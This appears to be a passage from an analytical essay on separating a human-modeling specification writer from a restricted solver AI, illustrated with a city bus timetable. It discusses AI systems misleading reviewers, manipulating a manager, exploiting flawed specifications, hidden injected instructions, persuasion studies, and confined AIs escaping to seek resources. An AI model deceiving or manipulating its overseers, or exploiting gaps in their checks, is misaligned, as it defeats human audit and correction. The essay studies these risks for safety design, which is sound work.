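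His objection is strongest when people judge the AI's answers. If a verifier is the only judge, predicting people doesn't help the restricted system succeed, because no one's opinion affects the verdict. The system might be able to build a crude human model from the cost formula, but its training would give it little incentive to do so. If the specification includes predictions of human judgment, however, modeling people could help the system satisfy it.

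### When a neural network decides what counts as harm

A learned neural-network predicate for "harm", as at Level 4 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, puts a human model inside the specification. Even if the restricted system's weights contain no knowledge of people, the system searches directly against a model of them. The network can also hold far more information than a choice from a list. A network with a million 16-bit weights could store up to 16 million bits.

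A simple curve can stand in for the network. Suppose developers ask passengers how objectionable various waits are, from 0 to 50 minutes, and the following formula fits the answers, with w for the wait in minutes:

objection(w) = 1 − (1 − w/50)²

The value rises from 0 for no wait to 1 for 50 minutes, then falls back to 0 at 100 minutes. Nobody in the survey waited longer than 50 minutes, so the data do not constrain the curve beyond that point.

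The specification accepts a timetable if the objection to its longest wait is at most 0.2, and it asks for as few buses as possible. The city has ten loop routes that each take an hour. With a bus every 5 minutes, the objection is 0.19 and the city needs 120 buses. With a bus every 100 minutes, the objection is 0 and the city needs 10. A search for the acceptable timetable with the fewest buses will therefore return the 100-minute one. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because minimizing the number of buses leads the search to timetables where the curve happens to be wrong.

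The symbolic rule "nobody waits more than 5 minutes" accepts waits of up to 5 minutes and no others. It can still leave things out, such as crowding, but a reader can see every condition it contains. A reader could also spot the fault in this one-line curve, but not in a network with a million weights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that, because of Goodhart's law, a specification may have to be highly accurate, particularly for a system with strong planning abilities. More data will not always provide that accuracy, because most sources of data about preferences, even in unlimited supply, would fit several different accounts of what people want. Many methods of inferring preferences also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences.

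The manager would surely notice a 100-minute wait. Errors that the network shares with its human judges are worse. Suppose the network learned from managers' approvals of past timetables, and those managers rarely looked at Sunday evenings. It would learn, correctly, that poor Sunday evening service does not reduce approval. A search could then cut that service to save buses, the learned predicate would accept the result, and the manager would overlook the cut. An accurate model of the reviewers therefore undermines the independent audit that the ban on human models was meant to protect.

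### Rejected timetables and rewritten specifications

Suppose the manager rejects a timetable because buses leave the stadium full. The specification writer adds a condition on crowding, and the restricted system searches again. The new condition contains information about what the manager noticed. If the system remembers earlier rounds, it also has a record of what people turned down. Adjusting the system's weights after each rejection would be riskier still. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can teach a model to mislead its reviewers, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites a second set of experiments with the same result.

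If the system starts afresh each time, it keeps no record, but the people who debug it still select among its versions. Kumar and Garrabrant call this selection "outer-loop" optimization and consider it weaker than "in-loop" optimization, where the system searches for results that its human model rates highly. A search might compare a billion timetables in one run, while a manager might review 20 in a year.

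Twenty yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 20 bits, since they have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible outcomes. If the project ends at the first approval, the limit drops to about 4.4 bits, because approval can come in any of the 20 rounds or not at all, which leaves only 21 possible histories. Explanations can carry more, since a single comment that could have been any of a million equally likely comments carries about 20 bits.

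Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how this kind of information weakens a test. They studied analysts who check one hypothesis after another against the same held-back data. An analyst who uses earlier answers to choose the next hypothesis may end up with one that fits only those data. Suppose that any procedure fixed in advance fails with probability at most β, and that the earlier answers amount to k bits. Then:

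probability of failure ≤ 2ᵏ × β

There are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of answers, and the procedure that follows from each history fails with probability at most β. Adding these probabilities over all the histories gives the bound.

A city could test timetables on 200 hidden days, drawn at random, and reject any timetable that strands passengers on any of them. If nobody had any information about the hidden days, a timetable that strands passengers on one day in ten would pass with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.4 billion. After 20 bits of earlier verdicts, that probability could be as high as about 1 in 1,350. After 30 bits, it could be as high as about 3 in 4, so the test would guarantee almost nothing. The true risk may be much lower, but to keep the same guarantee, the city would need about seven more hidden days for each extra bit.

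Selecting model versions by human votes has already distorted a prominent ranking of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing one of 27 conveys less than 5 bits of information. Yet if all 27 were equally good and their scores varied only by normally distributed chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

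Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the ranking. When they raised the share of such data from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of this gain may reflect real skill at answering what users ask, but the researchers conclude that developers can fit their models to the ranking without improving general quality. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has models in the ranking.

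### Why a count of bits does not measure danger

Bits measure how far information narrows a set of possibilities, not what a system can do with it. Whether the manager checks Sunday evenings is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, but that could be enough for the system to hide a ruined service. Thousands of bits about the best height for seats would not help it do that.

A few bits can also identify something very rare. If one timetable in a million is both harmful and able to get past the reviewers, a system choosing at random would almost never find it, but the right 20 bits would be enough to identify it.

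The danger also depends on what the recipient already knows. If a system has no model of humans, a rejection may only let it rule out one timetable. A system with detailed profiles of two kinds of manager could use the same bit to decide which profile applies, and then predict hundreds of other judgments. A 20-bit limit is therefore more reassuring for a restricted system than for a general language model doing the same job.

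Garrabrant faced the measurement problem in his 2021 conversation with Shah. He described what overseers might look for inside an AI in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that two things reveal about each other. But he did not propose it as the test of whether a system models people, and he suspected that nobody had yet invented the right concept. Another participant thought that mutual information was too low a bar and that a better measure would first exclude physics and other background facts.

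A comment on Christiano's post describes a possible test in which developers train an AI so that a second program, given the AI's internal states, cannot extract facts about people. According to the comment, this works only if the second program cannot produce those facts without the internal states, because otherwise its correct answers would not show that the AI contains them. If developers ensure this by limiting the program's time or computing power, the AI may contain the facts in a form that the program fails to detect.

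### Feedback on reasoning and feedback on results

Developers also give the restricted system feedback when they first train it to search. A verifier is useful here because its verdict depends only on the specification and the timetable. In the notation for conditional entropy:

H(verdict | specification, timetable) = 0

The system could learn a great deal about scheduling from a million verdicts, but nothing about people that was not already in the specifications. This limit does not apply to human verdicts, and it offers little protection if the specification contains a learned predicate.

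Comments on the system's reasoning bring in information from outside the specification. An engineer who marks one argument as unclear and another as suspicious reveals what engineers find unclear or suspicious. Shah and Garrabrant agreed on this, and Shah thought it unavoidable unless good reasoning has a standard independent of people.

Giving up such feedback has drawbacks. Shah noted that most of the oversight schemes he favored could work with overseers who judge only results, or even with a program in place of the human judge, but he was much less enthusiastic about these versions. Garrabrant compared going without this feedback to running a large evolution. A system that gets no guidance on how to reason must discover it, and may arrive at methods that people find alien and hard to understand. He regarded this as a different kind of risk from manipulation and was unsure which was worse,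 so he wanted researchers to work on both.

For a timetable, this drawback may be acceptable, because the verifier can check the result no matter how strangely the system found it. The drawback is more serious when the specification is weak. The verifier cannot detect that the system is exploiting the missing condition on crowding, but an engineer who read the system's reasoning might notice.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

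Software can strip a symbolic specification of everything the search does not need. It can replace "passenger" with x and delete comments, but the numbers remain, including the weight of 0.5 on standing. Software can also start a fresh copy of the restricted system for each task. This prevents the system from comparing one manager's specification with another's, but also from using what it learned about scheduling from earlier requests. A form with fixed menus limits the information further, but it excludes any wish that its designers did not foresee.

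Developers can replace a learned predicate with a conservative rule, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a specification might require that nobody wait more than 5 minutes and that no bus be more than half full. This would protect passengers without a network that predicts their discomfort, but it would reject many good timetables, and the city would need at least 120 buses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a more ambitious kind of rule, under which an AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world or find out about it. Such a rule might also discourage an AI from learning about people, though the paper acknowledges that these approaches have their own difficulties.

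Sometimes developers can avoid the difficult concept by specifying the behavior of the whole system. The same paper points out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even if they cannot define what it means for its cameras to recognize objects correctly. For buses, the specification could limit how many people are still at the stadium stop half an hour after a match, a number that software can count. The limit would not cover discomforts that nobody knows how to measure.

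If no symbolic rule is adequate, the verifier can keep the network and return only "yes" or "no". The restricted system would not receive the weights, but a search that submitted a million timetables could still collect up to a million bits. Limiting submissions would reduce that number but make the search less effective.

Replacing open-ended goals with limits also helps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, because this reduces the incentive to keep optimizing. In the earlier example, a limit of 120 buses would have removed the reason to prefer 100-minute waits, although the search could still have found them by chance. The city would have given up any savings from running fewer than 120 buses.

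For revisions, Dwork and colleagues designed a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-back data. If a hypothesis performs about as well on those data as on the data the analyst already has, the program only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the result on the held-back data with random noise added. A city could protect its hidden test days the same way, provided they resemble the days the buses will run. Debugging would be slower, because engineers who see only a noisy failure rate cannot tell that the trouble is at the stadium.

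Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and let each developer test no more than, for example, three private versions at a time. A city could similarly cap the number of revisions and keep every rejected timetable on file, so that reviewers know how many attempts came before the one they are checking. With a cap, an honest project might run out of revisions before it had a usable timetable. Using new reviewers for the final check would make it more independent of the earlier rounds, but a city may have only a few people who know what happens at the stadium after a match.

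## Which risks are removed, which are moved and which remain

Developers can keep the restricted system largely ignorant of people, but the specification writer still knows a great deal about them. A critic could say that the ban on human models therefore achieves nothing, because it only changes which system has one. This is the *relocation argument*. It is a reconstruction, since neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor their critics set it out in this form. It grows out of the condition in *Thoughts on Human Models* that only people, or systems without human models, should turn tasks into specifications. The argument runs as follows:

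1. The restricted system needs a complete formal task.
2. A plain request does not determine one.
3. Whatever fills the gap reliably must model people.
4. The risks of human modeling attach to whichever system does the modeling.
5. Therefore the ban moves the risks and does not remove them.

The premises support the conclusion only if it means that some of the risk ends up in the specification writer. It could also be read as the stronger claim that the ban gains nothing and the arrangement is as dangerous as a single system that models people and does all the work. That reading needs the further assumption that each risk keeps its full size when it moves. This assumption is not part of premise 4, so someone can accept all four premises and still favor the ban.

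Premises 1 and 2 hold for the bus timetable, with qualifications. The restricted system works only from the text it receives, but a conservative specification does not have to cover everything the manager wants. Premise 2 is nearly false for a task like the Olympiad problem, whose wording determines almost every part of the formal statement.

### Whether filling the gap takes a human model

Premise 3 is ambiguous because "whatever" includes people. People do model people, but the 2019 risks concern AI systems. When planners write a menu of options or a service standard, they fill the gap themselves, and an AI can copy their choices into a formula without a human model. The premise has to say that any *AI system* that fills the gap reliably must model people. That claim is plausible for requests that no existing form or standard covers, and false for the rest.

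A human model also does not make guesses reliable. In the earlier example with 24 possible specifications, a writer that guessed everything would usually have been wrong. The human model is most useful for choosing good questions, which may take less knowledge of people than guessing the answers.

Arbital's entry on AI systems barred from modeling minds in detail suggests how little human modeling a specification writer might need. It allows an approved class of simple human models and possibly a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. A specification writer of this kind could interpret "nobody" as meaning passengers, but could not predict which argument would calm a doubtful manager. If developers could build such a writer, premise 3 would be true, but much of the danger of manipulation would not move to the writer along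 with the human model.

Arbital outlines two ways to enforce such limits. An AI with a clean design could detect when a problem was turning into one about minds and route it to the approved models. Alternatively, the AI could run on a known algorithm without improving itself, and people would approve each new subject before the AI modeled it. The entry warns that this approval takes constant vigilance, because an AI might try to open a new subject involving people every second.

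Current language models fit neither design. They learn what people mean and what persuades people from the same conversations, and no one approves the subjects one by one. For now, a city that wants a flexible specification writer has to accept one with a detailed model of people.

### Whether the risks travel with the model

Premise 4 is the weakest because a human model rarely causes harm on its own. A system can get a bad timetable past its reviewers only if it knows about the reviewers and has many timetables to choose from. It can manipulate the manager only if it can communicate with the manager. A threat against human values works only on a system that acts to protect them. A single system may meet all these conditions, whereas the arrangement gives the human model to one system and most of the search to another.

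Suppose timetables differ in how appealing they look to a reviewer, and this appeal is normally distributed and unrelated to their quality. A single system that compares a billion timetables by predicted appeal will find one about 6 standard deviations above the average. A specification writer that picks the most appealing of ten drafts will get one only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The restricted system may also compare a billion timetables, but it cannot rank them by appeal, so the one it chooses will be about average in appeal.

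However, the benefit of comparing more candidates grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A writer that compared a million drafts would reach about 4.9 standard deviations, not far below the single system, so developers would have to limit the writer's search as well as its knowledge.

The two systems can also end up working as one. Suppose the writer may send 1,000 specifications to the restricted system, look at the timetables it returns, and keep the one the manager will probably like best. The chosen timetable would be about 3.2 standard deviations more appealing than average, even though the restricted system has no information about the manager.

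Drexler (2015) recognized this general problem in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, which described an early version of the separation. He imagined an advanced AI that rewrites another AI to be as small as possible while still able to learn. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of the system. A compact learner would drop whatever it could pick up later, including vocabulary. However intelligent it was, it could not work out whether its users spoke English or Klingon, because languages are accidents of history. Developers would then teach each copy of the learner only what it needed for a narrow specialty, such as proving theorems.

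Drexler proposes an "interface-communication specialist" between these solvers and their users. It would discuss and clarify tasks with users in a limited part of ordinary language, and exchange formal representations with the solvers. This is close to a specification writer, except that it would also translate results back for the user. Drexler cautions that developers could build a risky system out of safe components, so they must examine the whole as well as the parts. He also thinks it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

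For the buses, a strict rule that the specification writer never sees a timetable would keep the parts from combining. A manager who rejected a timetable would have to describe the problem in words, and the writer would revise the specification from that description. This would make revision slower and less precise. The rule would also prevent the writer from helping with the second review, when the manager might want an expert to explain the result.

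### The 2019 risks one by one

The split between the assistant and the restricted system affects some of the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant list more than others, because the risks depend on different combinations of knowledge, search and contact with people.

| Risk | In a single system that models people | With a separate specification writer | Size after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | The system can favor designs that impress reviewers | The writer can favor wording that impresses them | Smaller for the timetable, but not for the specification |
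| Wrongly encoded values | A bug can turn a strong search against anything people value | A bug can turn it against what the specification mentions | Much smaller, unless the specification contains a learned predicate |
| Manipulation | The system can influence everyone it deals with | The writer can influence the manager | Mostly moved, and smaller only if the writer is weaker |
| Threats | Outsiders can threaten the values the system protects | The restricted system protects only a narrow task | Smaller, but the specification becomes a target |
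| Mind crime | The system predicts people throughout its search | The writer predicts people while it drafts | Probably smaller |
| Unexpected agents | They may arise in predictions of people or in the search | They may arise in either system | About the same |

Audits of the timetable improve the most, provided that the specification contains no learned predicate and the manager requests few revisions. The manager also now reviews both the specification and the timetable. Suppose a flawed specification passes the first review 30 percent of the time, and a timetable with the resulting flaw passes the second 10 percent of the time. If the reviews were independent, only 3 percent of flawed specifications would lead to an approved timetable. They are not fully independent, because the same person conducts both, and a manager who never thinks about Sunday evenings will overlook poor service then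 in both reviews.

The risk from wrongly encoded values shrinks because the specification contains so little. In the earlier example, every wait is capped at 10 minutes and the restricted system must minimize waiting and standing. If a bug reversed the sign of the objective, the system would maximize waiting and standing, but the cap would still limit each wait to 10 minutes. The same bug would be far worse if the specification used a learned predicate for "harm", because the system would search for whatever the network classified as most harmful.

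If a bug trained the specification writer toward the lowest ratings, as happened to the text model with the flipped signs, the writer might produce a terrible specification, but people would have a chance to read it before a stronger system acted on it. A bug that made its specifications only slightly worse would be harder to notice.

Threats are much less effective against the restricted system, because it pursues short waits and has no general concern for people. The writer knows what people value but has no power to protect it. However, outsiders could more easily direct the restricted system, which is the stronger of the two, by changing its specification. They might do this by hiding instructions in a document that the writer reads. The specification is a short text, so the city can protect it with ordinary security, for example by checking that the restricted system received exactly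 the version that the manager approved.

Whether mind crime becomes less likely depends on how many predictions are needed and how detailed they must be. A single system might use its human model for each of a billion timetables, whereas the writer might use its model a few hundred times during a conversation. Choosing between the longest and the average wait also doesn't seem to require simulating a person in detail.

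The ban on human modeling has the least effect on the risk of unexpected agents. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modeling added only slightly to this risk. Even without any knowledge of people, a strong search for solutions might produce an agent, and the assistant that writes the specifications could still produce one by predicting people.

### What a ban on modeling people leaves out

A system can also reason about agents without knowing that they are human. In the discussion after Garrabrant and Shah's 2021 conversation, a listener pointed out that such a system might attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was already dangerous, though less so than thinking about people. He was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. Shah said anyone who pursued this approach should probably also forbid reasoning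 about agency in general.

Arbital lists recursive self-improvement and the modeling of distant hostile superintelligences among the difficulties that seem to come with advanced models of minds. A restricted system could raise both without modeling humans, so Arbital's ban also covers modeling other AI minds and the system's understanding of itself.

The protection may also weaken as the restricted system becomes more capable. Shah thought that an AI only somewhat smarter than humans would be less risky if it were confined to science and engineering than if it modeled people. He found a confined AI much more frightening at far higher levels of ability. If it had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he saw such systems as a way to postpone the problem until people had better tools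 for solving it, and that he did not want to depend on them forever.

### Telling modeling from manipulation

Garrabrant's strongest reason for keeping human models out is that overseers could detect a breach of a total ban but could not tell legitimate modeling of people from manipulation. He remarked that the 2019 post does not mention this reason.

Shah accepted that oversight becomes harder as the permitted behavior gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about how well people could oversee such systems. He suggested in the discussion that it might help to train a system on situations designed to provoke bad behavior, look inside its network for concepts related to deception, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. He expected systems to pick up some information about people, but he also expected overseers to be good enough to prevent manipulation.

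Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about which approach was more promising overall. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability that systems without human models would be significantly easier to align, and a small but real probability that such systems would be powerful enough to "save the world". Considering the whole plan and not only its risks, Shah thought the approach that uses human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

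Splitting the work lets overseers use each man's preferred safeguard where it has the fewest drawbacks. They can treat any sign that the restricted system is thinking about people as an alarm. They can also give the specification writer feedback on its reasoning, because it already models people and the feedback would add little to that modeling, as with Shah's marketing AI.

This does not overcome Garrabrant's pessimism. If overseers cannot tell an honest writer from a manipulative one, their feedback may only teach the manipulative one to look honest. For example, an honest writer might ask, "Should the limit apply to the average wait?" because the average is a common measure. A manipulative writer might ask the same question because it expects the manager to agree without thinking about the edge of town.

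People can at least recognize cruder manipulation in text. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model checked 30 conversations for 11 objectionable tactics, including false information and impersonating an authority. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed its verdicts and agreed with 95 percent.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most verdicts were probably "absent". The study also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which measures agreement beyond chance:

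kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 95 percent, but the implied agreement by chance was about 74 percent. The students also saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The conversations came from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The result gives some support to Shah's optimism about reading transcripts, but it is not evidence about finding a hidden purpose behind an innocent question.

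### How persuasive current models are

The specification writer spends its time talking to the person whose approval it needs, so its skill at persuasion matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

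AI moved attitudes by about 14 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Debaters who had competed at world championships moved them 6 points less than AI, even though they had prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Coaching reduced the gap to about 4 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, also moved attitudes about 6 points less than AI.

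In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a neutral conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense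 that their partner had lied.

One precaution is to limit the specification writer to a form that permits only short questions and a few words of explanation. This would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The writer might still be as persuasive as a skilled debater, though, and a short explanation might leave out something the manager needs to know.

The effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections months away, but less so for a specification, which the manager approves once, soon after the conversation. A waiting period before approval might help, though the follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week.

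The experiments differ from specification writing in that researchers told the models to persuade, whereas a city would tell its writer to find out what the manager wants. Most topics were also political, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A manager who knows the bus network well may be harder to sway about crowding than a volunteer is about a policy.

Models often try to persuade when asked to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models attempt persuasion, regardless of whether they succeed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tried to persuade simulated users on clearly harmful topics in 56 to 74 percent of cases, depending on which models judged the attempts and played the user. It tried nearly every time on topics the study classed as "undermining control".

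Unrequested persuasion is closer to the manager's situation. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines whether language models use persuasive techniques unprompted in everyday conversations, and describes earlier audits of models for persuasion as practically nonexistent. Until researchers test specification writers this way, a city cannot assume that telling them to ask neutral questions is enough.

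### Small errors and strong solvers

The specification writer may be weaker than the restricted system, but it decides what that system pursues. Suppose a city has ten spare buses, and each would save passengers 500 minutes of waiting a day wherever it ran. Under the specification, the restricted system must save as much waiting as possible, but each minute saved in the east of the city counts as 0.99 and each minute in the west as 1. Sending all ten buses west scores highest, so an exact search will choose that plan, even though a human planner might ignore such a small difference and divide the buses evenly.

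The same error can be harmless. Suppose instead that the city must divide 40 buses between two equally populated districts, and that a district with b buses has an average wait of 200/b minutes. With equal weights, the best division gives each district 20 buses and an average wait of 10 minutes. With weights of 1 and 0.99, the best division is still 20 and 20, because moving a bus from the east to the west would lengthen waits in the east by more than it would shorten them in the west.

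The error matters so much more in the first case because every additional bus is equally useful there, so nothing makes the search stop favoring one side. The two examples show that the size of an error in the text is a poor guide to the damage it can cause. They don't show how common such specifications are in practice.

A writer that wanted to favor the west would need only to change one number and tell the manager that the change adjusts for differences in traffic. Software could test how sensitive the result is to each number by changing it slightly, rerunning the search, and reporting any large change in the result. This test needs no human model and works even if nobody suspects the writer. It would miss an omission, such as a specification that did not mention crowding, because there would be no number to change.

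Making the writer weaker may reduce deliberate manipulation but increase mistakes. Weak models have been poor at writing specifications, and the best results in the Lean audit came from frontier models with tools. If turning a manager's wishes into a sound specification takes nearly as much ability as planning the timetable, developers cannot keep the writer much weaker than the solver.

### Compared with one system, and with people alone

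Whether the arrangement improves safety also depends on what the city would otherwise do. If the alternative is to give the whole job to a single AI that models people, splitting the job has two advantages. The timetable comes from a system that cannot aim for the manager's approval, and people can inspect, test and store the written goal before the search begins. No such text exists when a single system's aims are spread across the weights of its network. The capture-the-flag experiments showed that people are poor at judging what a specification allows, but they can at least use software to analyze it.

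The single system has one safety advantage, which is that its knowledge of people remains available during the search. If it comes across a timetable that leaves passengers stranded at the stadium, it can recognize that the manager would object, even if no one mentioned crowding, whereas the restricted system has only the text of the specification. Splitting the work therefore reduces the danger of a system that knows what people want and misleads them, but increases the danger of one that follows a faulty instruction exactly. If the single system reliably tried to do what people wanted, splitting the work would increase the overall risk.

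The city could instead have people write specifications without a language model, so that no AI system would need to model people. Compared with that, using a language model adds a risk of manipulation. It also makes mistakes more uniform. Planners in 100 cities will forget different things, but if they all use the same language model, their specifications may all have the same omission.

But people working alone make many errors. If errors were independent, someone with the 28 percent error rate of the researchers who wrote formulas for *Little Tricky Logic* would get ten formulas right only about 4 percent of the time. At the 97.5 percent validity that the Claude agent reached in one round of the Lean audit, ten specifications would all be valid about 78 percent of the time. The comparison favors the agent, because it had software to test its drafts and the researchers did not. It also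 covers only requests already written out in detail. Still, a city that refused a language model's help would probably have to accept simpler specifications or pay experts for much more of their time.

Millions of people already talk to language models that know a great deal about humans, so using one to write specifications does not introduce human modeling into the world. The extra risk comes from giving such a model influence over the goals of a stronger system. If the manager would otherwise ask a chatbot for advice before writing the specification by hand, some of that influence would exist anyway.

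Whether the solver stays restricted may depend more on expense and usefulness than on safety. Commenting on the 2019 post, Shah argued that avoiding human models makes strategic sense only if nobody first builds more useful systems that use them. He thought this would require either very strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of its rivals. A specification writer makes the restriction less of a handicap, because the city gets help from a model that understands people even though the solver doesn't. But the city still has to pay for two systems and extra reviews, and revisions take longer. If a general model can plan the buses by itself for less money, the manager will need a reason to keep using two separate systems.
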